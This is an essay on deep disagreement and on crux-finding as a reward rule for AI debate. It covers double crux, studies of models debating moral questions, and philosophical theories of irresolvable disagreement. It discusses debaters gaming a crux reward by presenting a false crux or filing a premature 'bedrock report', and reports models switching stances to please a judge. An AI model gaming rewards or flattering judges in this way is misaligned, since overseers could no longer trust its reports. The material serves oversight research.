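# Deep disagreement and moral disputes that have no identifiable crux

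## What is a crux, and why reward an AI debater for finding one?

People who disagree about a public question often turn out to disagree about something narrower. Two neighbours who disagree about lowering a speed limit may differ only on whether lower limits prevent deaths, and a good traffic study could then bring them to agree. A claim like this is a *crux*, meaning that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the disputed question. Other disputes, including many moral ones, seem to have no crux. Philosophers call a dispute a *deep disagreement* when it rests on a clash between the parties' basic principles, including principles about what counts as a reason.

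The difference has started to matter in AI safety research, where researchers have proposed training and supervising AI models by having two of them debate a question in front of a judge and rewarding the winner. On moral questions, nobody can check the judge's verdict against a known answer, so it is doubtful whether winning should be rewarded. An alternative is to reward the debaters for finding the crux, but then someone has to decide how to reward them when the dispute has none.

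### Cruxes and double cruxes

The technique called double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. The standard account is Duncan Sabien's essay *Double Crux* (2017). It concerns two people, one of whom believes a statement A while the other believes its negation. They search together for a second statement, B, with three properties:

- They disagree about B as well. The first person believes B and the partner believes not-B.
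- B is crucial to the first person's belief in A. If B turned out to be false, that alone would make this person think A false too.
- Not-B is crucial in the same way to the partner's belief in not-A.

Such a B is a *double crux*, a claim that the two parties disagree about and that is a crux for both. In Sabien's example, A is the view that middle school students should wear uniforms. B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The partner thinks this is wishful thinking.

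Sabien counts finding B as a success even before anyone has settled whether B is true, because of what the two people already agree on. The first person believes A because they believe B, and the partner believes not-A because they believe not-B. Each would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. So both accept "if B then A" and "if not-B then not-A", and they disagree only about whether B is true. For these two people, A is true exactly when B is, so B is logically no stronger than A, but it is useful because they can check it more easily.

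CFAR's handbook breaks the search into five steps, which Sabien, in the handbook version of *Double Crux*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Find a disagreement. It may be a flat contradiction or a difference in confidence, as when one person thinks a claim 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Operationalise it. Define the terms, pick specific test cases, and where possible argue about what to do instead of about which thing is better.
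3. Seek double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and compare lists with the other, or the two can work jointly, each saying what would make them stop believing their claim.
4. "Resonate", which means spending time on both sides of B in imagination to see whether one's view of A really moves.
5. Repeat. If B is still too abstract to investigate, look for a C beneath it, then a D, until there is something to research or test.

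The fourth step exists because people can be wrong about their own cruxes. Sabien acknowledges that a pair may settle B conclusively and one of them may find that their belief in A has not shifted. The handbook's wording is looser than the essay's, since it requires only that B have the potential to change either person's mind about A. The essay's stricter wording is safer for a reward because almost any relevant consideration has some potential to change someone's mind.

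All of this rests on workshop experience. Sabien reports some preliminary success but says the technique has not been formally studied. It also requires confidence that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, even if nobody could ever find it, which is awkward for moral disputes. Sabien advises pairs to talk more about what they could observe and less about what is good or bad. Someone who doubts that moral questions have clear-cut answers can still apply the method to the factual beliefs underneath a moral view. But the five steps offer little to a pair who agree on all those facts and still disagree morally. Sabien mentions that some people quickly come to feel their position is fundamental and won't break down any further, and responds with tips for looking harder.

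### AI debate and the missing answer key

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game that most later work builds on. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater defending a falsehood will tend to lose to an opponent who points out the flaw, and the judge can supervise models that know far more than the judge. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, a judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time.

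The researchers could calculate those percentages because every image came with a label, which moral questions lack. Irving and colleagues remarked that a person could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether argument would move human judges away from mistaken moral sentiments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) wrote that nobody can measure whether debate produced the correct answer when there is no other source of truth. They recommended starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and they expected the work to get harder as the questions became more value-laden.

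They also expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good, even after ideal reflection with their biases and ignorance removed. If so, there may be no single set of correct answers. They warned that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. If a judge readily accepts statements that reinforce a bias, debaters have a reason to make more of them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) makes the related argument that the need for a ground truth weakens the case for using debate in contested domains.

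Experimenters can give debaters a very strong incentive to win. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions to debaters name winning as the primary objective and forbid them to concede. When one of the two statements is true, this is a reasonable way to show the judge the best case for each. But in a moral dispute, a debater under these rules gains nothing by naming the real source of the disagreement.

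### Two studies of models debating moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that lying means defending what one *believes* to be false, whereas earlier experiments had only assigned debaters to positions that *were* false. They collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for a stance on each. They put each question five times and then again in paraphrase, and dropped it if any model's stance changed with the wording, which left 145 questions. In this study, a model's "prior belief" is its stance on a question that passed this test.

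The four models then debated one another in every pairing, with three turns each of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one debater beats the other. All four models rated higher when arguing for their prior belief than when arguing against it. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

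Other results from the same experiments make that difficult to rely on. When GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against that model's prior belief, without knowing which were which, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. In some debates, models chose their side after reading a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with their belief, and they frequently switched to the judge's side. When debaters spoke in sequence, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing. Over repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same stance about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it.

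Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own prior opinions explain much of this last figure. But one side may also have been stronger on many of the questions, since some of the dilemmas were fairly unambiguous. Without an answer key, the data cannot separate the two explanations. The study had no human judges, and the researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak. Even at face value, the main result is that models are more persuasive when they argue for the stance they already have, so a model with a mistaken moral stance would be more persuasive when defending the mistake.

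Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models try to agree among themselves without a judge. They used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers decide who was at fault, and selected the 1,000 that had divided readers most from a larger set. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each chose one of the forum's five verdicts (the writer is at fault, the writer is not, everyone is, nobody is, or more information needed), gave reasons, read the others' reasons and could then revise, for up to four rounds. The models answered in parallel under one protocol and took turns under the other, where later speakers saw the verdicts already given in that round. Including further runs on open-source models, the study ran more than 30,000 debates.

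When the models answered in parallel, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict on only 3.1% of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most conforming of the three. Each matching verdict already given in the same round multiplied its odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude. Debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 on the same dilemmas ended in agreement after one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. The order also affected the verdicts in three-way debates. More than 70% of dilemmas ended with the writer cleared when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, and that effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

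There is some evidence that agreement was more than imitation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label the values each explanation appealed to. In parallel debates that began in disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates where they never agreed. But a model that changes its verdict will probably also adopt the reasons that go with the new one, so the overlap does not show that those reasons caused the change. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and the exact figures will be out of date because newer models have replaced all three. The results still suggest that a consensus on a moral question may depend on who spoke first, so it is not a reliable sign that the better argument won.

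### Paying for the crux instead

Sabien's handbook text says that people who argue to win have a motive to hide what would change their minds. They may bury the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points and hope that the opponent wastes time on the irrelevant ones. A *crux reward* is a training or judging rule meant to reverse this incentive by rewarding a debater for identifying a crux, not for winning the debate. The rule requires a way to check that the parties' views depend on the claim the debater named. Because that is a question about the parties, the rule doesn't require an answer key to the moral question.

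Pieces of this already exist for questions of fact. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drew on double crux to design an alternative to debate. Two models look for the premise or step they disagree on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this procedure and 49.2% with standard debate. However, the questions came from expert-level tests with known answers, and the researchers looked only at cases where at least one model had the right answer. They also classify outcomes by the correct answer, as both models right, both wrong, or still split. This scheme has no category for a moral dispute in which neither side is making an error. The procedure also uses only prompting, with no training reward.

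One way to reward cruxes by results is to measure how far they shift the odds on a prediction market. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scores models this way, though the best models only narrowly beat a random baseline. Any such reward needs a check, because a model's own claim that something is a crux is poor evidence. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, found that the cruxes a model names before forecasting have little relation to the ones that actually divide its forecasts.

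### Ana and Ben

A proposed law would permit assisted dying by letting doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives. Ana supports the law and Ben opposes it.

In version 1 of their dispute, Ana believes that vulnerable patients would not be pressured to ask for death, and Ben believes they would. Ana would oppose the law if she learned that such pressure was common, and Ben would support it if he learned that such pressure was rare. The claim about pressure has all three of Sabien's properties, so it is a double crux, and someone could study it. A debater that names it earns a crux reward even if the study will not be done for years.

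In version 2, Ana still supports the law and Ben still opposes it, and they may still disagree about pressure, but no fact would make either of them switch sides. If Ana learned that pressure is common, she would ask for stricter safeguards but still support the law. Ben would be relieved to learn that pressure never happens, but he would still oppose the law. They could keep repeating Sabien's five steps without finding a factual question whose answer would change either one's position.

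A rule that rewards only cruxes gives an honest debater nothing in version 2. It may well reward a debater that presents the claim about pressure as the crux, which will sound right because Ana and Ben do disagree about it. Suppose the rule also rewards a *bedrock report*, which states that the dispute has no crux and rests on a bedrock value difference, meaning a difference in what the parties value that would remain if they agreed on every non-moral fact. Then a debater in version 1 can earn the reward by giving up early and filing a bedrock report. It is hard to tell whether a dispute has no crux or nobody has found it yet, and how rare cruxes are in moral disputes is an open question.

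Irving and colleagues faced a similar problem with questions too hard for a debate to answer. They wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could win on any question by pleading ignorance, and debate would be useless. A bedrock report would need a comparable test. It is also unclear what Ana and Ben, or a legislator listening to them, would gain from hearing that their most basic values differ, even if that were true.

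## What makes a disagreement deep?

In version 2 of the assisted dying dispute, Ana and Ben could agree on every fact about pressure on patients and still disagree about the law. Whether their disagreement is deep depends on what "deep" means, and philosophers have defined it in several ways. Most of them were thinking of a different kind of dispute, such as the one between creationists and geologists over the age of the Earth, where the parties disagree about what counts as evidence.

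### Normal argument and its background

The philosophical discussion began with *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005), first published in 1985. Robert Fogelin was writing for teachers of informal logic, the study of everyday argument, and he illustrated such argument with two people planning an errand. One plans to pick up the fish last. The other wants to leave the supermarket until last, because otherwise the ice cream will melt. Either remark could end the discussion, but only because both people know the local roads and want fresh fish and frozen ice cream. They don't need to mention any of this.

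Fogelin calls an argument *normal* when the parties broadly share background beliefs, preferences and procedures for settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up. Someone who asks why anyone should trust official record books at all is no longer having a normal argument. Even rude remarks depend on the shared background. Calling a man pig-headed, for example, accuses him of resisting reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake.

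As the background that people share shrinks, Fogelin argues, argument between them becomes impossible, not just inconclusive. They may go on using words like "proves", but in doing so they appeal to common ground that they don't have. A *framework proposition* is a background commitment that people must share for argument to work, and a deep disagreement arises when the parties' framework propositions clash. Fogelin credits the idea to *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks.

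In a deep disagreement, both parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. The dispute continues even after they have answered all the ordinary criticisms of their arguments, and facts don't settle it. This distinguishes it from disputes that never end because one party is slow to understand or stubborn, which an impartial observer could establish.

Fogelin's first example is abortion. The two sides can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat, when brain waves appear and when it could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred. They still disagree about the moral status of the fetus, and that principle can't settle the question because it applies only to beings that have that status.

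The other example is affirmative action. Opponents of quotas argue that many beneficiaries have suffered no prejudice, that many victims of prejudice get nothing because they belong to groups the quotas don't cover, and that quotas disadvantage people who never benefited from discrimination. Defenders can accept all of this but reply that one group directed the prejudice at another, so the targeted group also has a claim to redress. Opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while defenders assume that social groups can have them too. Fogelin admitted that he saw no way to decide between these positions.

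Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, doubts that disagreements about abortion or quotas fit the definition, since the two sides can plausibly appeal to more fundamental moral principles that they share. Fogelin could answer that the sanctity of life is one such principle and doesn't settle the abortion debate, but he did not examine whether other shared principles could.

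Fogelin's paper also describes the source of deep disagreement in two ways. One is a clash between framework propositions. The other is a whole system of mutually supporting propositions, together with styles of acting and thinking, that lies behind a claim like "the fetus is a person." He borrows Wittgenstein's phrase for this, a *form of life*. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, separates the two accounts. In what Arroyo calls the logical model, certain beliefs are ultimate, so nobody could give good reasons for or against them. In the dialectical model, every belief is open to justification in principle, but neither party finds the other's reasons acceptable. This matters for a bedrock report because only the logical model implies that there is a particular belief a debater could name.

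### Hinge commitments

One way to develop the logical model starts from Wittgenstein's metaphor of propositions that stay fixed, like hinges, so that others can turn. A *hinge commitment* makes giving reasons possible but is not itself supported by reasons. Wittgenstein's examples include having two hands and never having been to the moon. Arroyo traces the reasoning to Aristotle's principle that the premises of a justification must be more certain than the belief they justify. If someone is as sure of having hands as of anything else, nothing they could cite, including the sight of their hands, would add support for that belief.

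Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, attributes four properties to hinge commitments. People are completely certain of them. They do not choose them or treat them as hypotheses. They rarely state them, and show them mostly in how they act. Finally, they do not give them up in direct response to reasons. For example, a philosophy student who realises that she has no rational basis for believing that she has hands goes on using them as before.

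Pritchard thinks hinges can differ between people. Someone who grows up where everyone takes God's existence as obvious will probably have religious hinges that would be alien to someone with a secular upbringing. He also expects hinges to differ between someone from a deeply conservative background and someone from a left-wing commune. He considers a clash of hinges a deep disagreement almost by definition.

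Pritchard thinks that the differences between people's hinges are superficial. In his view, all specific hinges express one overarching commitment, the "über hinge commitment", that we are not radically and fundamentally mistaken in our beliefs. The form it takes depends on the rest of a person's beliefs. An English speaker is certain of speaking English, and a Chinese speaker of speaking Chinese. A patient waking up after a serious car accident may have to look to see whether her hands are still there. Pritchard concludes that people can reason their way out of a clash indirectly, by changing the beliefs around a hinge. But the language example makes this look easier than it is, because the two speakers do not contradict each other, whereas a theist and an atheist do.

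Hinge theorists also disagree about whether a hinge can be true or false. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine points out that if it can't, nobody can be right or wrong about a hinge, so two people with different hinges have nothing to disagree about. On another version of the theory, a hinge is whatever people take for granted in a particular inquiry. A proposition then stops being a hinge once someone disputes it, so the creationist and the scientist would cease to have a deep disagreement as soon as they began to argue about its source.

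### The circularity argument

Michael Lynch holds that deep disagreements are about *fundamental epistemic principles*. A principle about how to form beliefs is fundamental if people can defend it only by relying on it. Lavorerio (2021), in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements*, quotes Lynch's main example. Abel asserts that the Earth is 7,000 years old, and Cain replies that the best explanation of the fossil record is that it is far older. Abel concedes that such inferences sometimes work, but says that the Holy Book overrides any other evidence about the distant past. Cain rejects the book as unreliable.

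Suppose each now has to defend his method. Cain might say that inferences from physical traces have a good record, but he can check that record for the distant past only by making further inferences from physical traces. If he appeals to their success with recent events, he assumes that what worked for recent events works for ancient ones, which is an inference of the kind that Abel questions. Abel might say that the book is reliable because God revealed it, but when asked how he knows this, he cites the book. Each defence will satisfy someone who already trusts the method but gives no one else a reason to trust it.

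Melchior quotes Lynch's four conditions for a deep disagreement, which amount to the following:

- *Commonality.* The parties share an epistemic goal. Cain and Abel both want to know how old the Earth is.
- *Competition.* Their principles pick out different methods as the most reliable in some domain, and those methods can produce incompatible beliefs.
- *Non-arbitration.* They accept no further epistemic principle that would settle the matter.
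- *Mutual circularity.* Each can justify his principle only with an argument that relies on it.

Circular arguments cause trouble when two of them compete and the parties share nothing that could decide between them. Circularity alone is not enough. Everyone who defends the reliability of memory has to rely on memory, but hardly anyone argues about whether memory is reliable.

It is doubtful whether Cain and Abel meet the conditions. Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, reports Thirza Lagewaard's objection that the standard cases involve only derived principles. Abel admits that inference to the best explanation sometimes works. He rejects its priority over scripture on one subject, and he may have reasons for this that Cain could examine. The objection is weaker against Klemens Kappel's version of the theory, which does not require a single pair of ultimate principles.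 Kappel holds that in a deep disagreement the local dispute is tied to more general ones about relevant evidence, standards of argument or proper methods.

Lavorerio tested the theory against the 2014 debate between the creationist Ken Ham and the science communicator Bill Nye. If Lynch were right, they would have argued mainly about the authority of the Bible, and Ham would have dismissed any evidence that contradicted it. But Nye mostly tried to show how well the evidence supports evolution, and Ham engaged with that evidence, either reinterpreting it or treating the scientific reading as a rival religion's interpretation. According to Lavorerio, Ham would even accept Cain's principle about the fossil record, because he thinks the record supports a young Earth.

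This is only one debate, and public debaters try to persuade an audience as well as an opponent, so Nye may have been speaking to undecided listeners. Ham's side provides a stronger case against Lynch, because a man who believed something only because he read it in a book would have little need to reinterpret fossils.

### Beliefs that support one another

*Do Deep Disagreements Motivate Relativism?* (Lavorerio, 2018) develops Fogelin's other picture, which has no bottom layer. Its example, from the philosopher Steven Hales, is a dispute between Diane, a Christian, and Jack, a philosopher, about whether human beings have immortal souls. Hales traces the dispute to their methods. Diane relies on revelation and Jack on rational analysis, and each method yields basic beliefs from which the person's other beliefs follow.

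Lavorerio objects that this wrongly separates Diane's belief in souls from her method. The belief is part of her doctrine, not just something her method happens to produce. It supports her beliefs about God, moral experience and the afterlife, and they support it in turn. Jack could not come to agree with her by changing his mind about the Bible alone, because to accept its authority about souls he would have to take on many other beliefs. On this account, a deep disagreement concerns a proposition embedded in a system of mutually supporting propositions that the parties do not largely share. The disagreement is spread across that system, so argument cannot resolve it as things stand.

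The account explains why Ham and Nye could argue about almost anything and remain in the same dispute, but it is vague. Most beliefs receive some support from others, and Melchior notes that Fogelin's version does not specify which kind of mutual support makes a disagreement deep. Lavorerio's phrase "not (largely) shared" is similarly vague. Ana and Ben share most of their beliefs about medicine, illness and law, and it is unclear how many they would have to share before their disagreement counted as normal.

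### How the accounts compare

*What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) proposes tests for a theory of deep disagreement, using the example of a creationist named Henry and his atheist neighbour Richard. They really do disagree, since they can't both be right about whether the Earth is more than 6,000 years old. Each offers what he takes to be reasons. Their disagreement spreads to other questions, such as whether God exists and whether fossils are evidence, and it persists. Two diners who get $20 and $22 for the same bill will normally agree once they recheck the sum, but Henry and Richard could keep repeating their reasons without agreeing.

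A theory of deep disagreement has to explain the disagreement's spread and persistence, and it has to be consistent with the disagreement being genuine and with the parties taking themselves to give reasons. Ranalli adds that it must say what the parties disagree over, which might be propositions, rules or norms, and what attitude they take to it, which might be belief or something else. Ranalli and Lagewaard (2022), in *Deep Disagreement (Part 1)*, extend the survey to disagreements about values and worldviews as well as beliefs and principles. *Belief beyond reason* (2025) follows them in treating spread and persistence as the agreed features of the paradigm cases.

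Ranalli finds that the theory of epistemic principles does better on these tests than the hinge theory. A claim that a method is reliable can be true or false, so people can disagree about it, and their dispute will spread to every question they use the method to answer. The hinge theory explains persistence well but raises doubts about whether the parties disagree at all. Ranalli thinks the main difficulty for the theory of epistemic principles is that deep disagreements are more varied than it allows.

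Ranalli deliberately does not require a theory to imply that deep disagreements are rationally irresolvable, partly because "rationally irresolvable" is ambiguous. It could mean that argument will not bring the parties together, that the evidence does not require them to take any particular attitude, or that they have no sensible course of action. Two people might fail to agree by argument and still have good reason to become less confident or to accept a compromise. Ranalli thinks the definition should leave open whether deep disagreements are irresolvable in any of these senses, whereas Lynch's non-arbitration condition builds irresolvability in.

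### Whether to drop the notion

Melchior argues that nothing could make the hinge theory of deep disagreement right and Lynch's theory wrong, because there is no shared concept to test them against. Philosophers can test a definition of knowledge against cases because people share an everyday concept of knowledge and have intuitions about when someone knows something. Fogelin, however, introduced "deep disagreement" by stipulation. On Melchior's view, the two theories describe different kinds of disagreement, and both kinds may exist.

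He adds that the term causes confusion. Some philosophers use it for disagreements about deep questions and others for disagreements that are hard to resolve. The literature provides good evidence of this confusion. Melchior writes that most theorists share Fogelin's view that reason cannot settle deep disagreements, while Lavorerio knows of nobody except Fogelin who has proposed it.

Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement" and study *rationally irresolvable disagreement* instead. In the 2023 paper he defines a disagreement as a difference in attitude towards a proposition, which each party may believe, reject or suspend judgment about. The parties resolve it if they end up with the same attitude through argument in a broad sense, which includes demonstrations and looking things up. He then distinguishes objective rationality, which is believing what the evidence supports, from subjective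 rationality, which is believing what you think it supports. Abel could be subjectively rational but objectively irrational, so anyone who calls his dispute with Cain irresolvable has to specify which standard they are using.

Melchior varies the creationist case to show that when people call a disagreement deep, they have in mind that it can't be resolved. In one variant, the creationist accepts a single geological method that can override the Bible, and the method gives an age of billions of years, which ends the dispute. In another, the scientist accepts one biblical passage that can override the scientific evidence. In a third, both trust a religious leader who is also a trained geologist. Melchior expects readers to feel that none of these disagreements was ever deep.

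Each variant gives at least one party a crux, in the sense used by the crux reward. The creationist who accepts the geological method would change her mind about the Earth if she changed her mind about what the method shows. So Melchior's proposal comes close to defining a deep disagreement as one without a crux, at least for cases like these. But the intuition he relies on is open to question. In the first variant, the creationist still ranks the Bible above every other method in geology, and the scientist still ranks it below all of them. By Fogelin's definition, their principles still clash, and they have just been lucky enough to find a way around the clash.

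There is also a case for keeping the word "deep". Newspapers and books described disagreements as deep long before 1985, usually meaning that they were lasting, heated and about something fundamental. The philosophical theories can then serve as hypotheses about why some disputes are like this. More than one can be right, just as iron deficiency and blood loss can both cause anaemia. This defence accepts Melchior's point that there are several kinds of deep disagreement. It also suggests why his replacement would not be enough for a mediator or a judge, since Ana and Ben could learn that their disagreement is irresolvable without learning anything about its source.

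### Clashes of evidence and clashes of value

Ana and Ben's disagreement is not deep by Lynch's definition, because they don't disagree about any epistemic principle. They may trust the same studies and use the same methods to find out how often patients come under pressure. Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, calls the definition too restrictive for similar reasons and would widen it to include fundamental normative and metaphysical principles.

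But the circularity argument does not automatically carry over to the wider definition. Cain argues in a circle because any check on his method of learning about the distant past has to use that same method. Suppose Ben believes that doctors must never help to end a life. He can defend this by appealing to judgments he and Ana share about other patients, or to the trust people place in doctors. He may run out of reasons that move her, but that would not make his argument circular. Anyone who extends Lynch's theory to values therefore needs a new explanation of why argument stops.

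Pritchard counts basic ethical and political disagreements as deep, but his four properties don't fit Ben's principle well. Ben states the principle whenever the law comes up, so it isn't tacit. He may also have held it for only a few years and have doubts about it. Commitments like "other people's suffering matters" are better candidates for ethical hinges, but Ana and Ben share those. The über hinge commitment is also about error in one's beliefs, so it applies to values only if valuing something is a kind of believing.

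People may be unable to justify a choice between values even when they are not certain of it. Arroyo recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his sick mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre considered the command to love one's neighbour and Kant's rule against treating people as mere means, found that neither settled the matter, and told the young man to rely on his feelings. Arroyo gives this as a possible example of an ultimate belief, although the young man was far from certain. The argument works by elimination, though, so it depends on Sartre having considered everything that could have settled the choice.

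In *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, Wee (2025) holds that the parties to a deep disagreement have radically different paradigms of some concept that is basic to reasoning. This account is closer to the moral case because it includes practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. It would fit Ben if he did not regard a patient's wish to die as any reason for a doctor to act, but it fits less well if he regards the wish as a reason and thinks that something else outweighs it.

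Ana and Ben might differ only in this last way. They could agree that relieving suffering and protecting life both matter, and agree about what counts as a reason for or against the law, but weigh those reasons differently. Fogelin allowed for this from the start by including shared preferences, as well as shared beliefs, in the background to normal argument. But he built his examples around beliefs about moral status and standing. He added only in his final note that deep disagreement can also come from different preference scales, which interact with beliefs and may make such disputes even more intractable than he had indicated. That note is the closest his paper comes to describing a bedrock value difference, and he did not develop it.

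Lavorerio's account extends to values more easily, because a system of mutually supporting commitments can contain both values and beliefs. Ben's opposition might draw on his views about medicine, dignity, old age and what families owe one another, which all support one another. If so, there may be no single claim that would change his mind about the law. The dispute could then lack a crux without resting on one basic value that Ben holds and Ana doesn't.

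## Can reason settle a deep disagreement?

Fogelin concluded that some disagreements, by their nature, have no rational resolution. If he was right, and if version 2 of the assisted dying dispute is deep, no argument from an honest debater could bring Ana and Ben together. Fogelin did not set out his reasoning step by step, and Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, finds two versions of it. In the version epistemologists discuss, the obstacle is the special nature of framework propositions. In the version argumentation theorists discuss, it is the parties' lack of common ground. Combined, they run roughly like this:

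1. People can resolve a disagreement by argument only if they share enough beliefs, preferences and procedures for one person's reasons to count as reasons for the other.
2. In a deep disagreement they do not share enough, because their framework propositions clash.
3. They can't repair this by arguing about the framework propositions, because each of these belongs to a whole system of beliefs and practices that the other party doesn't share.
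4. So they can't resolve a deep disagreement by argument.
5. Apart from argument there is only persuasion, which is not rational.
6. So they can't resolve a deep disagreement rationally.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so a critic has to reject step 1, 2, 3 or 5, or else dispute what it means to resolve a disagreement.

Fogelin had some reservations himself. He did not claim that deep disagreements are common, and he allowed that people can argue well or badly even during one. He also wrote that argument becomes impossible *to the extent* that the context stops being normal. Henderson suggests that Fogelin may therefore have meant impossible in practice, not in principle.

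### Common ground as a product of argument

Andrew Lugg replied the following year in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (1986). He argues that people can reach shared beliefs by arguing and don't need to have them before they start. One person can point out a strength in their own view that the other had missed, or a weakness in the other's view, and both may have to revise their positions. He notes that people on both sides of the abortion and affirmative action debates are plainly arguing, some of them very well, and that they share a great many beliefs. On affirmative action, he thought the two sides could at least negotiate a temporary position they could live with, and that they had already begun to move towards one. Nearly forty years later, Wee still used affirmative action as a standard example of a deep disagreement, so the movement has been slow at best.

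Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, uses an example to examine how Lugg's methods would work. Jill argues that people shouldn't be equal before the law because they aren't equal in intelligence or education. Jack replies that she is using "equal" in two senses. If Jill already accepts this distinction, or accepts other things from which Jack can derive it, he can persuade her by argument, but then their disagreement was shallow. If nothing she believes supports the distinction, he can only present it and hope she accepts it. Davson-Galle thinks all of Lugg's methods work in one of these two ways. He calls the second non-rational because Jill accepts a new claim without having a reason for it.

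This is a good objection to Lugg, but Davson-Galle also compares what Jack does to convincing someone that it is raining by opening a blind. Someone who sees the rain has not heard an argument, but their belief is no less reasonable. The comparison supports the claim that argument has limits better than it supports the claim that reason has limits.

Other critics think argument needs less common ground. Phillips (2008) argues in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument* that productive argument requires shared procedural commitments and skills, not shared beliefs about the topic. Ana and Ben probably meet this condition, since they can answer objections and accept the same rules of inference. Cain and Abel meet it less clearly, because they disagree about which procedure reveals the age of the Earth. But the condition only makes productive argument possible, and Ana and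 Ben could follow every rule and still not agree.

### Arguing about the framework itself

Fogelin considered the proposal to make framework propositions explicit and discuss them directly, which is close to what a crux reward would encourage debaters to do. He was sceptical because someone who asks why a fertilised egg counts as a person may be told about an immortal soul, then revelation, then a whole religious tradition.

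In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman doesn't see why this would put the proposition beyond argument. People can work out what follows from "groups have moral standing", compare it with similar claims and weigh objections to it, and some change their minds as a result. Feldman argues that a person's total evidence, however complicated, must support the proposition, count against it or be neutral, and that the person should accordingly believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment.

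He answers three possible defences of Fogelin:

- *Each side might have evidence that it can't convey to the other.* Feldman replies that people can at least report having such evidence, and the report has much the same force.
- *Two people might respond differently to the same evidence and both be reasonable.* In that case, he says, each should accept that the other's response is reasonable too, and it is hard to see what they still disagree about.
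- *Framework propositions might lie outside rational assessment.* Then nobody is justified in thinking that their own are the correct ones, and everyone should suspend judgment.

These answers work best for claims that are true or false. They work less well if Ana and Ben differ only in how much weight they give to relieving suffering and protecting life, the kind of difference Fogelin mentioned in his final note on preference scales. If a weighting can't be true or false, no evidence supports or counts against it, and it isn't clear what suspending judgment about it would involve.

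### Changing one's mind without an argument

Step 5 treats everything except argument as mere persuasion. In *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, Turner and Wright separate two claims that Fogelin treated as one: that argument can't resolve deep disagreements, and that reason can't. They defend the first. In one of their examples, students find a professor's door open and a steaming cup of coffee on her desk, and conclude that she will be back soon. The coffee settles the matter only because the students already know how fast coffee cools, that cups don't appear on desks by themselves, and much else. Someone who lacked most of this knowledge would need an education rather than a better argument. Most people are in that position with the biological case that all living things share an ancestor, because they would have to study biology before they could assess it.

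Turner and Wright reject the claim that reason can't settle a deep disagreement, because education and experience are also rational ways to change one's mind. If argument were the only rational way, much of what people sensibly learn would count as irrational. They agree with Lugg that people who disagree about a new stadium or rail line often build a shared understanding, but add that when people meet to work out their differences, as on an unruly jury, charm, social pressure and veiled threats also help produce agreement. They expect education to help least where people differ about values, since courses and experience often do little to change "different pictures of the good".

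Direct observation can also end a dispute. Two guests who disagree about whether a house has a fireplace can walk into the living room and look. On a more radical version of this idea, argument never resolves a real disagreement. If Abel accepts Cain's premises and the step from them to the conclusion, he was already committed to the conclusion, and Cain has only reminded him of it. If Abel rejects a premise, they now disagree about that premise as well as the conclusion. On this view, only a fact that both people experience can rationally resolve a dispute, and argument helps by showing them where to look.

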